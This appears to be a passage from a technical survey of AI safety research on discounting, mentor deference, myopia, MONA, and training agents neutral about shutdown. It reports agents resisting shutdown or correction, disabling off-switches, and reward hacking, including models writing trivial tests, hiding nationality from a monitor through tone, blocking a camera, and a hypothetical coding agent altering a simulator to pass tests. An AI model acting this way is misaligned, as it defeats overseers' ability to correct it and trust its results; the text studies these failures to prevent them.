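Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, control caution with a separate parameter, β, between 0 and 1. Their agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across these models. A higher β includes less likely models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

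If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent defers to its mentor. Otherwise, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate what the mentor would achieve. It defers if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

In the two-environment example, the agent starts with equal belief in both environments. With β = 0.95, it keeps both models. A and B then each have a worst-case value of 0, counting reward from the next state on, so the agent defers. With β = 0.4, it keeps only one model and acts on a guess.

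Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that is not too complex to detect, some model matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as the agent keeps that model, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so it either does something else or defers. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

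1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the weight the agent initially gives to the model in which E ends all reward. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it.

If w is one in a billion, a guarantee of 99% requires β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest improving the initial weights by letting the mentor act alone at first. They concede that computing the agent's beliefs is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and they do not say how quickly the agent's performance approaches the mentor's.

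The discount factor γ does not appear in the safety formula. A future with zero reward is worth zero at any γ, so even an impatient agent avoids unprecedented events if its β is high enough, while a patient agent with a low β may fail to avoid them.

Cohen and colleagues describe a related agent called Mentee, which defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee that Mentee will eventually match its mentor requires a bounded effective horizon. A constant γ meets this condition, but a horizon that keeps growing with the agent's age does not.

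### Correction after a mistake

People can also let an agent act and correct it later. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calculates how much this costs if the supervisor can replace the agent's policy with any other. Suppose the correction comes after t steps, and from wherever the agent then is, it can certainly return to its starting state within k steps. The loss is then at most

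1 − γ^(t+k)

of the difference between the best and worst values available from the start. In the worst case the agent goes back and begins again, so it receives the best possible stream of rewards t + k steps late.

If t + k is 20, the bound is 88% at γ = 0.9, 18% at γ = 0.99 and 2% at γ = 0.999. The bound holds whatever the correct reward function is, so the supervisor can work out that function while the agent is already running.

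The bound depends on the agent being able to return to states it has left. In Turner's counterexample, the first move takes the agent permanently to one of two states, and the supervisor finds out only afterwards which was better. Any policy can then lose everything it could have gained, however patient the agent is. If every state can be reached from every other, Turner proves that the agent loses nothing at γ = 1 when the supervisor corrects it within a fixed time, but only conjectures that it loses little when γ is slightly below one.

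### If the advisor makes mistakes

Kosoy's advisor must avoid traps in every state, including states it has never seen. This is a strong requirement because the agent asks for help when it is unsure what is safe. Suppose the advisor has a 1% chance of entering a trap at each handover. The risk of entering a trap is 10% over ten handovers and 63% over 100. Since a more patient agent hands over more often, the advisor's error rate has to fall as γ rises just to keep the total risk constant.

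One mistake by the advisor can also mislead the agent. Suppose the advisor runs the pump hard once and it happens not to break. Every hypothesis in which running the pump hard is a trap also implies that the advisor would never do it, so the agent immediately rules out all of these hypotheses. If running the pump hard is harmless under one of the remaining hypotheses, the agent may start running it hard and soon break it.

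The requirement is easier to meet if the advisor only has to act safely, not recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who watches the agent and intervenes may not notice that an unfamiliar sequence of actions leads to disaster, but might never carry out that sequence themselves because it is so complicated. Designers can also choose the advisor to suit the task. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying, a surgeon for surgery, or an automated agent that people already trust to be safe.

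Even a perfect advisor cannot help an agent that does not realise it should ask. An agent that has left out the right explanation can be confident that a fatal action is safe, so Kosoy's list of hypotheses must include the true one, and Cohen and Hutter's set of models must include the true world.

### If the agent has a different objective

All these results assume that the advisor's idea of an acceptable outcome fits the agent's objective. In Kosoy's model, the reward function is fixed in advance, is the same under every hypothesis, and determines what counts as a trap. If the agent earns nothing after a shutdown, an advisor that might shut it down fails the first condition. A 1% chance of shutdown at each handover would leave the agent a 37% chance of still running after 100 handovers. In that case, a more patient agent has more reason to avoid asking the advisor.

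The same conflict arises when a supervisor corrects the agent. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.999 can move freely between two rooms, and its current reward function gives 1 per step in the first room and 0 in the second. After 20 steps, its supervisor realises that the rewards should be swapped and corrects the function. Under the new reward function, the delay has lost about 2% of the available value. Under the old one, the correction removes about 98%. Turner's bound shows that the supervisor loses little when a correction comes late, but it gives the agent no reason to accept the correction. Turner acknowledges that the agent may act to avoid correction and sets that problem aside.

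Pessimism may help if the agent is unsure what its reward depends on. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators enter its reward at a keyboard. In one of the agent's models, reward is whatever someone types there, so seizing the keyboard would earn the agent extremely high reward. In another, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, so seizing the keyboard would earn it very little. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps both models and judges the plan by the second. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and say it does not settle the matter.

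The agents in these theorems also ask for help less often as they learn. Once Kosoy's agent is confident about how its environment works, it stops deferring to its advisor, even if its operators would still like to be consulted.

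## The view that agents should not care about a long future

An agent that cares about a long future has something to lose when people switch it off. Some researchers would therefore shorten the agent's horizon, so that distant rewards count for little or nothing. Others would leave the agent patient but give it no preference about how long it runs.

### Agents that care only about the present

A myopic agent, one with a discount factor of γ = 0, considers only its immediate reward. It would not give up any of that reward to prevent a later shutdown.

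(Forum posts on this subject can be confusing. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes its myopic agents as having "a time discount rate of zero" but means a discount factor of zero. In economics, a discount rate of zero means that γ is 1 and the agent does not discount at all.)

The main hope for myopia is that it would prevent deception. An agent with unwanted goals might behave well until people trust it and then pursue those goals, which means giving up reward now for more later. *Open Problems with Myopia* models this choice with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in the current round and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press it makes the same kind of trade-off as a deceptive one, so designers who want a myopic agent want it to press the button. It does so only if its discount factor γ is below 0.1.

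Even an agent with γ = 0, which cares only about the current round, might refrain from pressing the button. Suppose it believes that its predecessor in the previous round reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it probably gets 0, so an agent that accepts this reasoning refrains. Uncertainty about which round it is in can have a similar effect. If a press takes 10 from every round after the thousandth, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is in one of those rounds has a reason to refrain.

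Myopia also makes an agent wasteful. With γ = 0, the water-pump program runs the pump hard and never uses a step for maintenance. Most useful work includes steps whose benefits come only later, so a purely myopic agent needs some other source of foresight.

### A cut-off date

A milder proposal lets the agent plan, but only up to a fixed date. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* considers an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, which places no value on anything that happens after the cut-off. A plan to manipulate people takes time to devise and more time to produce a benefit. If the benefit would come after the cut-off, the oracle has no reason to pursue the plan, and it might even describe the plan to its operators if that brought it a reward now.

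An agent with a cut-off ignores all later payoffs, however large, whereas ordinary discounting only reduces their weight. With γ = 0.99, for example, an agent would give up 1 unit now for anything above about 23,000 units a thousand steps later. A fixed cut-off also keeps the agent's plans consistent over time.

But such an agent has no reason to leave anything in good condition. If the pump program gives equal weight to every reward until a cut-off date, it runs the pump gently until seven steps remain and then runs it hard. The pump has a 52% chance of being broken by the cut-off.

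Shortening the horizon of an agent with good goals can therefore make it more destructive at first. It becomes harmless only when the horizon is too short for it to do much damage, and how short that is depends on its abilities. An agent that could seize a computer network within an hour is still dangerous if its horizon is the end of the day. As agents become more capable, the horizon has to get shorter, while the tasks people want to give them may take longer. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) doubt that any horizon is both long enough to preserve an agent's abilities and short enough to be safe.

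### Long-run judgement from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way for a myopic agent to do work that requires foresight. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the researchers developed it at Google DeepMind. Training rewards each action with

r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training ignores all later rewards, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The overseer can be a person or another AI system, and can spend as long as necessary on the estimate, but must not base it on what actually happened after the action.

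The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning gave earlier actions credit for later rewards.

In the first environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

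In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions.

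The third was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that optimised over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The fully myopic agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find a horizon that was long enough for this and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

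Reward hacking returned in the loan task when Farquhar and colleagues broke the rule against using outcomes. They based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application, and the agent learned to pass the nationality to that copy.

MONA removes the training incentive to prevent a later shutdown, unless the overseer approves of actions that keep the agent running. But the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now. It can also exploit errors in the reward for a single step, such as by hard-coding the expected answers to its tests.

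The method also limits performance to strategies whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for much more capable systems, whose plans people may be unable to check, and do not recommend it for current ones.

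### Patience without a preference about lifespan

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes keeping the agent's concern for the future but removing its preferences about when it shuts down. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. POST, short for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
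- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent that makes paperclips always chooses a two-step life with five paperclips over a two-step life with four. But it chooses at random between a one-step life with one paperclip and a two-step life with a million, and still does so if the longer life has another million. This violates Completeness, so POST avoids Thornley's earlier theorem that an agent can rarely be indifferent to shutdown.

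Thornley answers the objection that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time by arguing that, outside training, an agent almost never chooses a definite lifespan. Whatever it does, people might or might not shut it down early, so its actions change only the probability of early shutdown.

The next step is the principle that an agent with no preference between lifespans should not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Similarly, if an ice cream shop spun a wheel to choose a customer's flavour, a customer with no preference among the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley calls this property Neutrality. If two options leave the same lifespans possible, and one is at least as good at every lifespan and better at some, a neutral agent always chooses that one.

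In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| Choice | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that gives it one more paperclip whichever lifespan it gets.

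Discounting does not change the neutral agent's choice. If paperclips made at the second step count γ times as much as those made at the first, allowing shutdown is worth 1 in one case and 1 + 2γ in the other, while resisting is worth 0 and 2γ. Allowing shutdown is therefore better by exactly 1 in both cases, whatever the value of γ. By contrast, an agent that maximises its expected discounted total would resist whenever γ is above 5/8.

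The agent can still use γ to decide between rewards now and later. Suppose it can earn a user $1 at the first step, or invest and earn $3 at the second. Investing is worse if the agent runs for only one step and may be better if it runs for two, so Neutrality does not settle the choice. Thornley adds conditions that make the agent multiply an option's value at each lifespan by a fixed weight and add up the results. The agent then acts like a person who is certain that they cannot change their chance of dying at each moment, and who would still save for next year.

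With equal weights on the two lifespans, taking the dollar is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and investing is worth 0 + 3γ, so the agent invests if γ is above 2/3. If the real chance of an early shutdown is 1%, designers can choose weights of 0.01 and 0.99 to match, and the threshold falls to about 0.34.

### Where neutrality goes wrong

A neutral agent can be reckless. Thornley describes one that can earn a user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It will earn another $100 at the next step if it is still running. The chance of that is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more for any given lifespan. Thornley answers that the agent will not resist shutdown, so people can retrain it to care whether it breaks the law.

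Neutrality also prevents resistance only if resisting makes the agent worse off at some lifespan and no better off at any other. Suppose an agent that survived after trying to resist would learn that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips at the second step. Resisting is then worth 0 or 10, compared with 1 or 3 for allowing shutdown, and an agent that gives both lifespans equal weight resists. Thornley thinks it would make only a feeble attempt, because surviving after one would be even better evidence of power. In Thornley's version of this case, the attempt raises the agent's chance of avoiding the early shutdown from 10% to only 10.01%.

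A neutral agent may also benefit from building a robot in advance that resists the agent's shutdown only if the agent's prospects turn out to be good, because more of its longer lives would then be good ones. Thornley argues that such arrangements would usually take more resources than they are worth. The agent might also create other agents that are not neutral. In an online reply about *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers concedes that POST alone does not guarantee against this, but expects that a neutral agent would not spend resources on hiding what it is doing.

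### Training agents to satisfy POST

To train a POST agent, Thornley and colleagues let it repeat the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. They reduce its reward for choosing a lifespan that it has already chosen often. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier attempts with the same lifespan, k is the number of possible lifespans and m is the most the agent could collect in the lifespan it chose. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, penalises repetition. It is unrelated to γ, which discounts for delay within one attempt.

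Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lifespans, and the agent chose the long one on its first two attempts. On the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for a long life and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it cannot remember its previous choices, so Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each lifespan with equal probability and then collect as much as possible within it.

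They first tested this in small grids where an agent collected coins. In the main example, each attempt ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. A neutrality score of 1 means that the agent chose the two lifespans equally often, and 0 means that it always chose the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins, discounted by γ = 0.95, that the agent collected within its chosen lifespan. Agents with the new reward scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94.

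Calculating m assumes that designers know the best possible result for each lifespan, so Thornley and colleagues also tested agents without this correction. When one lifespan offered a coin worth 1 and the other offered a coin worth between 0.1 and 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5, which means the split between lifespans was no more uneven than about 89 to 11.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to neural networks and language models. They trained two kinds of grid agent, using the standard algorithms PPO and A2C, and tested them in grids they had not seen before. They also trained two small language models on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, in its June 2026 version, gives these results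 on new grids and new kinds of task:

| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, POST training | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

For the language models, "ordinary" means before the extra training. The grid agents with ordinary rewards were more useful than the POST agents in the grids they had trained on but less useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the POST agents from fitting their training grids too closely.

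A more direct test of shutdown behaviour measured whether the language models would give up part of their score to change when they shut down. In one question, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which would leave a draft scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a later one, which would leave a draft scoring 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the draft would then score one point less in either case. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse.

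The training questions involved no probabilities, yet the models became more neutral here too. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of questions on which paying was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to under 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

These results are promising but fall well short of Neutrality, which requires a zero probability of accepting a worse result to influence shutdown. A model with an independent 30% chance of doing so on each question would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten questions. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming less likely to influence shutdown even when that improved the result at each lifespan. Answering a question that states every probability is also much easier than recognising the same choice in the middle of a long task.

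### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same lifespan. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long life and collects 100. A POST agent chooses at random and collects 50.5 on average, but both score 1 for usefulness. As the number of coins in the long life grows, the POST agent's average loss approaches half of them. With ten lifespans to choose from, the loss can approach nine tenths.

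Thorstad compares the agent to a person who reasons that they should not pay their taxes because they would rather have kept the money whether or not they go to jail. The mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely.

Thornley had already responded to a similar comparison. The tax-dodger's reasoning fails because the tax-dodger prefers freedom to jail. A POST agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. This shows that the agent is coherent, but its user may still care a lot about getting 100 coins instead of 1.

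A better answer is that the random choices belong mostly to training. After training, nearly every option leaves every lifespan possible, so a neutral agent can make long-term investments and choose consistently. It also protects itself from accidents, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so an accident does not count as shutdown. A neutral robot that expects the signal at a fixed time will wait for a gap in traffic before crossing a road, since a collision would prevent it from earning rewards before the signal.

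The remaining drawback is narrower and applies to tasks where the agent's behaviour affects whether people keep it running. It can still be large, as in the stealing example, where the user loses $97 in expectation. Retraining can fix each case only after someone notices it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and they plan to measure how well neutral agents perform when lifespan counts towards the result.

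## When a safe fallback beats carrying on

One argument is that patient agents resist shutdown, and another is that they gain by asking for advice. The two arguments assume different values for stopping, and are often based on different parties' rewards. One model can cover both if it values every outcome by the designers' objective, regardless of what the agent wants.

In this model, a system that carries on working is worth 1 per step to its designers. A safe fallback is worth s per step, where s lies between 0 and 1, and a trap is worth 0 forever. The values below are normalised, so a fallback that starts now and lasts forever is worth s.

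The value of s depends on what the designers can do instead. If a hospital switches off a scheduling program and returns to an older method that works 70% as well, s is 0.7. Even a shutdown that produces nothing can have a high s if the trap is worse than nothing. Suppose a working system is worth 1 per step, a shutdown 0 and the trap −1. Adding 1 to every reward and halving the result leaves all the comparisons unchanged and gives an s of 0.5.

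### When the risk arises

The simplest risk is a single gamble at the start. Suppose that carrying on means installing an update that has a probability q of ruining the system for good, and that otherwise the system earns 1 per step forever. Carrying on is worth 1 − q, so the fallback is better exactly when its value s exceeds 1 − q. If q is 10%, for example, the fallback must be worth more than 0.9.

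The discount factor cancels out because raising it adds as much weight to the rewards the designers would gain by carrying on as to those they might lose. Being more patient therefore gives them no extra reason for caution. The discount factor matters only for one-off losses. If switching to the fallback loses 20 steps' reward, the normalised value falls by 0.2 at γ = 0.99 but by only 0.002 at γ = 0.9999.

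A hazard that recurs at every step is different. If carrying on leads to a trap with probability h after each step, its normalised value is

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γh).

With h at 0.1%, this is 0.91 at γ = 0.99, 0.50 at γ = 0.999 and 0.09 at γ = 0.9999. It tends to zero as γ approaches one, so any fallback with s above zero beats carrying on once the effective horizon exceeds 1 + (1 − s)/(sh) steps.

| Value of the fallback (s) | Effective horizon above which it wins, for h = 0.1% |
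|---|---|
| 0.9 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 |
| 0.1 | 9,001 |
| 0.01 | 99,001 |

For the water pump, where s is 0.5 and h is 10%, this gives the same 11 steps as before. Since the choice is the same at every step, the designers should fall back at once or not at all.

Designers rarely know the hazard, and using their average guess can mislead them. Suppose they think the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% per step. The average is about 0.5%, which would make carrying on worth 0.17 at γ = 0.999. The correct value is 0.54, found by calculating the value for each hazard and then averaging. Designers who used the average hazard would therefore wrongly choose a fallback worth 0.3 over carrying on.

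The difference arises because a system that is still running after a thousand steps almost certainly has the lower hazard. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) describes a result by the economist Martin Weitzman that holds for the same reason, which is that someone unsure which constant rate to use should discount the very distant future at the lowest of the possible rates.

The expected hazard also falls while the system survives, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022). If guesses about the hazard follow the exponential distribution that Fedus and colleagues use and average 0.1% at the start, the expected hazard falls to 0.05% after 1,000 steps without an accident and 0.01% after 9,000. So the case for falling back is strongest at the beginning.

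A hazard may also fade by itself. For example, a new machine may be most likely to fail in its first few hours. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves at each step, it adds up to only 2%, so the system has about a 98% chance of surviving forever. The table gives the value of carrying on for three patterns of risk.

| γ | Known hazard of 0.1% | Unknown constant hazard, averaging 0.1% | Hazard of 1% that halves each step |
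|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.99999 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

With the halving hazard, a fallback worth 0.9 is worse than carrying on at every discount factor. Patience favours the fallback in the long run only if the hazards over all future steps add up to infinity. This can happen even when the hazard falls steadily. In the middle column, the expected hazard keeps shrinking, but so slowly that the chance of surviving forever is zero.

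### Pauses and recoverable mistakes

Suppose the hazard halves with each step whether or not the system is running. Switching the system off for five steps then raises the chance of survival from 98.0% to 99.94%, which is worth the lost reward if γ is above about 0.996. If the hazard fades only because operators find and fix faults while the system runs, pausing does not improve the chance of survival.

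More generally, suppose that a pause of T steps lowers the risk of a single gamble from q₁ to q₂ and that the system earns nothing meanwhile. Going ahead at once is worth 1 − q₁, and pausing first is worth γᵀ(1 − q₂). The designers should pause when

γᵀ > (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₂).

A pause of 100 steps that cuts the risk from 10% to 2% is worthwhile when γ exceeds about 0.9991, which corresponds to an effective horizon of roughly 1,200 steps. For the same reduction in risk, the longest worthwhile pause is about 8.5% of the effective horizon, or 85 steps at γ = 0.999 and 851 at γ = 0.9999.

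The threshold for γ falls to about 0.998 if a simpler system earns half the usual reward during the pause. It rises to about 0.9997 if there is a 5% chance that nobody restarts the system, for example because the project loses its funding. With a 10% chance, the pause is not worthwhile at any γ, because the chance of ending up with a working system is only 88%, compared with 90% for going ahead immediately.

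Designers may also have to decide how long to pause. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and halves with every 100 steps of pausing. At γ = 0.999, they should not pause. The best pause is about 280 steps at γ = 0.9999 and 610 at γ = 0.99999, so making the horizon ten times longer adds only about 330 steps to the pause. At γ = 1 there is no best pause because waiting longer is always better, as in the earlier example.

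If the system can recover from its mistakes, a fallback is hardly needed. Suppose it normally earns a reward of 1 per step, but each step has a 0.1% chance of an error that stops all reward for 20 steps, after which the system works normally again. On average it runs for 1,000 steps between errors, so its long-run reward is 1,000/1,020, or about 0.98 per step. A very patient designer would prefer a fallback only if it were worth more than that. If the system could not recover from these errors, the value of carrying on would tend to zero.

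Long recovery times weaken this conclusion. If each error takes 1,000 steps to repair, the long-run reward is 0.5, and many fallbacks would do better. A mistake therefore counts as recoverable only if the repair is short compared with both the time between mistakes and the effective horizon.

### Whose rewards are discounted

The formula for a constant hazard also gives an agent a reason to disable its off-switch. For an agent that receives no reward after shutdown, shutdown is the trap, the chance that people order it is the hazard, and disabling the switch replaces the safe fallback. Saklakov derives takeover thresholds by comparing disabling the switch with carrying on.

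The designers and the agent can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same facts and the same γ. For example, suppose carrying on has a 0.1% hazard of a catastrophe that ends all value for people but leaves the agent running and collecting its reward.

| Outcome | Worth to the designers per step | Worth to the agent per step |
|---|---|---|
| The system works as intended | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown | 0.3 | 0 |
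| Catastrophe | 0 | 1 |

At γ = 0.9999, carrying on is worth 0.09 to the designers and shutdown is worth 0.3, so they prefer shutdown. The agent prefers to carry on, which is worth 1 to it, while shutdown is worth 0. At γ = 0.99, carrying on is worth 0.91 to the designers, so they would carry on too. In this example, raising γ creates the conflict by changing what the designers prefer, since the agent prefers to carry on at every γ.

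If the agent valued all three outcomes as the designers do, it would accept shutdown whenever they would want it to. Patience helps in that case, because a patient agent gives enough weight to the hazard. But raising γ cannot make an agent value shutdown at 0.3 if its objective assigns shutdown a value of 0.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also judge an agent by its designers' true objective, although the agent pursues an imperfect substitute. Their model has no discount factor. They treat a whole future as one outcome and assume that a very capable agent picks the policy that scores best on the substitute.

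One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company still has the grid it had before, and even random actions would probably cause only minor trouble. Suppose the agent is highly capable and its objective penalizes power cuts and failed simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the sensors' safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Doing nothing is a good fallback for the company, even though it scores worse on the agent's objective.

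Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information the substitute objective must contain about the true one for a very capable agent to perform above a chosen safety level. The bound is large when safe outcomes are rare and when the agent is unlikely to be able to bring about any particular outcome. In the second case, the designers must in effect specify many safe alternatives.

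How much this limits designers depends on the numbers. Suppose the safety level is 0.5, pursuing an unrelated goal scores about 0.01, and the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any given outcome. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that an adequate plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. An extension allows learning to carry over within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

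Designers can also limit an agent's optimisation instead of choosing between a fallback and an unrestricted agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited agent can do better than the best uninformed policy, even if its objective contains very little information about what the designers want. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It establishes that a suitable objective and degree of limitation exist, but not how to find them.

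### How model error grows with the horizon

All these comparisons assume that the designers can calculate the value of carrying on. Saklakov suggests treating an agent's gain from takeover as significant only if it exceeds 5%, to leave room for estimation errors, but calls the figure somewhat arbitrary. No fixed margin can be right for every γ, because the same small error about what happens at each step has a larger effect over a longer horizon.

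The simulation lemma is the standard bound on the difference between a policy's value in a model and its value in the real environment. Suppose the model has the rewards right but puts a share δ of the probability on the wrong next state (the total variation error). The error in the policy's value, as a fraction of the largest possible value, is then at most γδ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.001, this bound is about 10% at γ = 0.99 and 99.9% at γ = 0.999, where it rules out almost no error.

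Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof exaggerates the error. It lets the model misplace another 0.1% of the probability at every step, even after the misplaced shares add up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the model and reality still agree on, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound, again as a fraction of the largest possible value, is

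γδ/(1 − γ + γδ).

| γ | Usual bound, δ = 0.001 | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 1,000% | 91% |

The values in the last column are one minus the values of carrying on under a constant hazard of 0.1%. The worst possible error is to be wrong about a trap. In Lobel and Parr's example, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 in one environment. In the other, each step also has a probability δ of moving it permanently to a state with a reward of 0. If designers plan for the first environment but the agent is in the second, they expect a value of 1 and get 0.50 when δ = 0.1% and γ = 0.999.

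The example reaches this bound exactly, so no further analysis can tighten it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from changing how the model learns. An agent that chooses a policy with the wrong model can also lose up to twice the error in a single policy's value, which at γ = 0.999 is again almost all the value available.

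Both bounds describe the worst case. If every mistake were recoverable within 20 steps, a 0.1% error could reduce long-run value by only about 2%. But designers who cannot rule out traps need a lot of evidence. About 3/h steps without an accident are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a constant hazard is below h. Showing that carrying on is worth at least 0.9 therefore takes an accident-free record of about 27 effective horizons, and showing that it is worth at least 0.5 takes about three. Designers can collect the record faster by running many copies, but only if all the copies face the same hazard as the final system.

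Another response to an unreliable model is to plan over a shorter horizon. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes work by Jiang and colleagues in which a planner used a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate it. Intermediate values worked best, and the best value rose as the planner learned from more data. *POMRL* (2022) uses the same idea to define an optimal planning horizon, which is long enough to include valuable later rewards but short enough to limit the buildup of model errors.

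*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a planner that uses a learned model to look ahead a fixed number of steps. On four simulated control tasks, the best lookahead was between 6 and 14 steps. With a lookahead of 20 steps, the planner performed 8.8% to 85.8% worse on three of the tasks than it did at its usual setting. The planner replans from a real observation at every step, which corrects its earlier prediction errors unless one of its actions has done lasting damage.

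But a shorter planning horizon is a poor defence against traps. Suppose the pump's owners discount the future at γ = 0.99 but lower the program's γ to 0.9 because they distrust its model. The program then runs the pump hard, and the owners get 18 instead of 100. Lowering γ reduces the effect of model errors, but it also reduces the weight given to permanent damage that the model predicts correctly.

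### Keeping a baseline until there is evidence of a gain

Safe policy improvement deals with uncertainty by treating the known policy as the default. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its aim as using a fixed dataset to find a policy that, with high probability, improves on a given baseline in the real environment. Some versions require the new policy to do at least about as well as the baseline in every environment close enough to the one estimated from the data.

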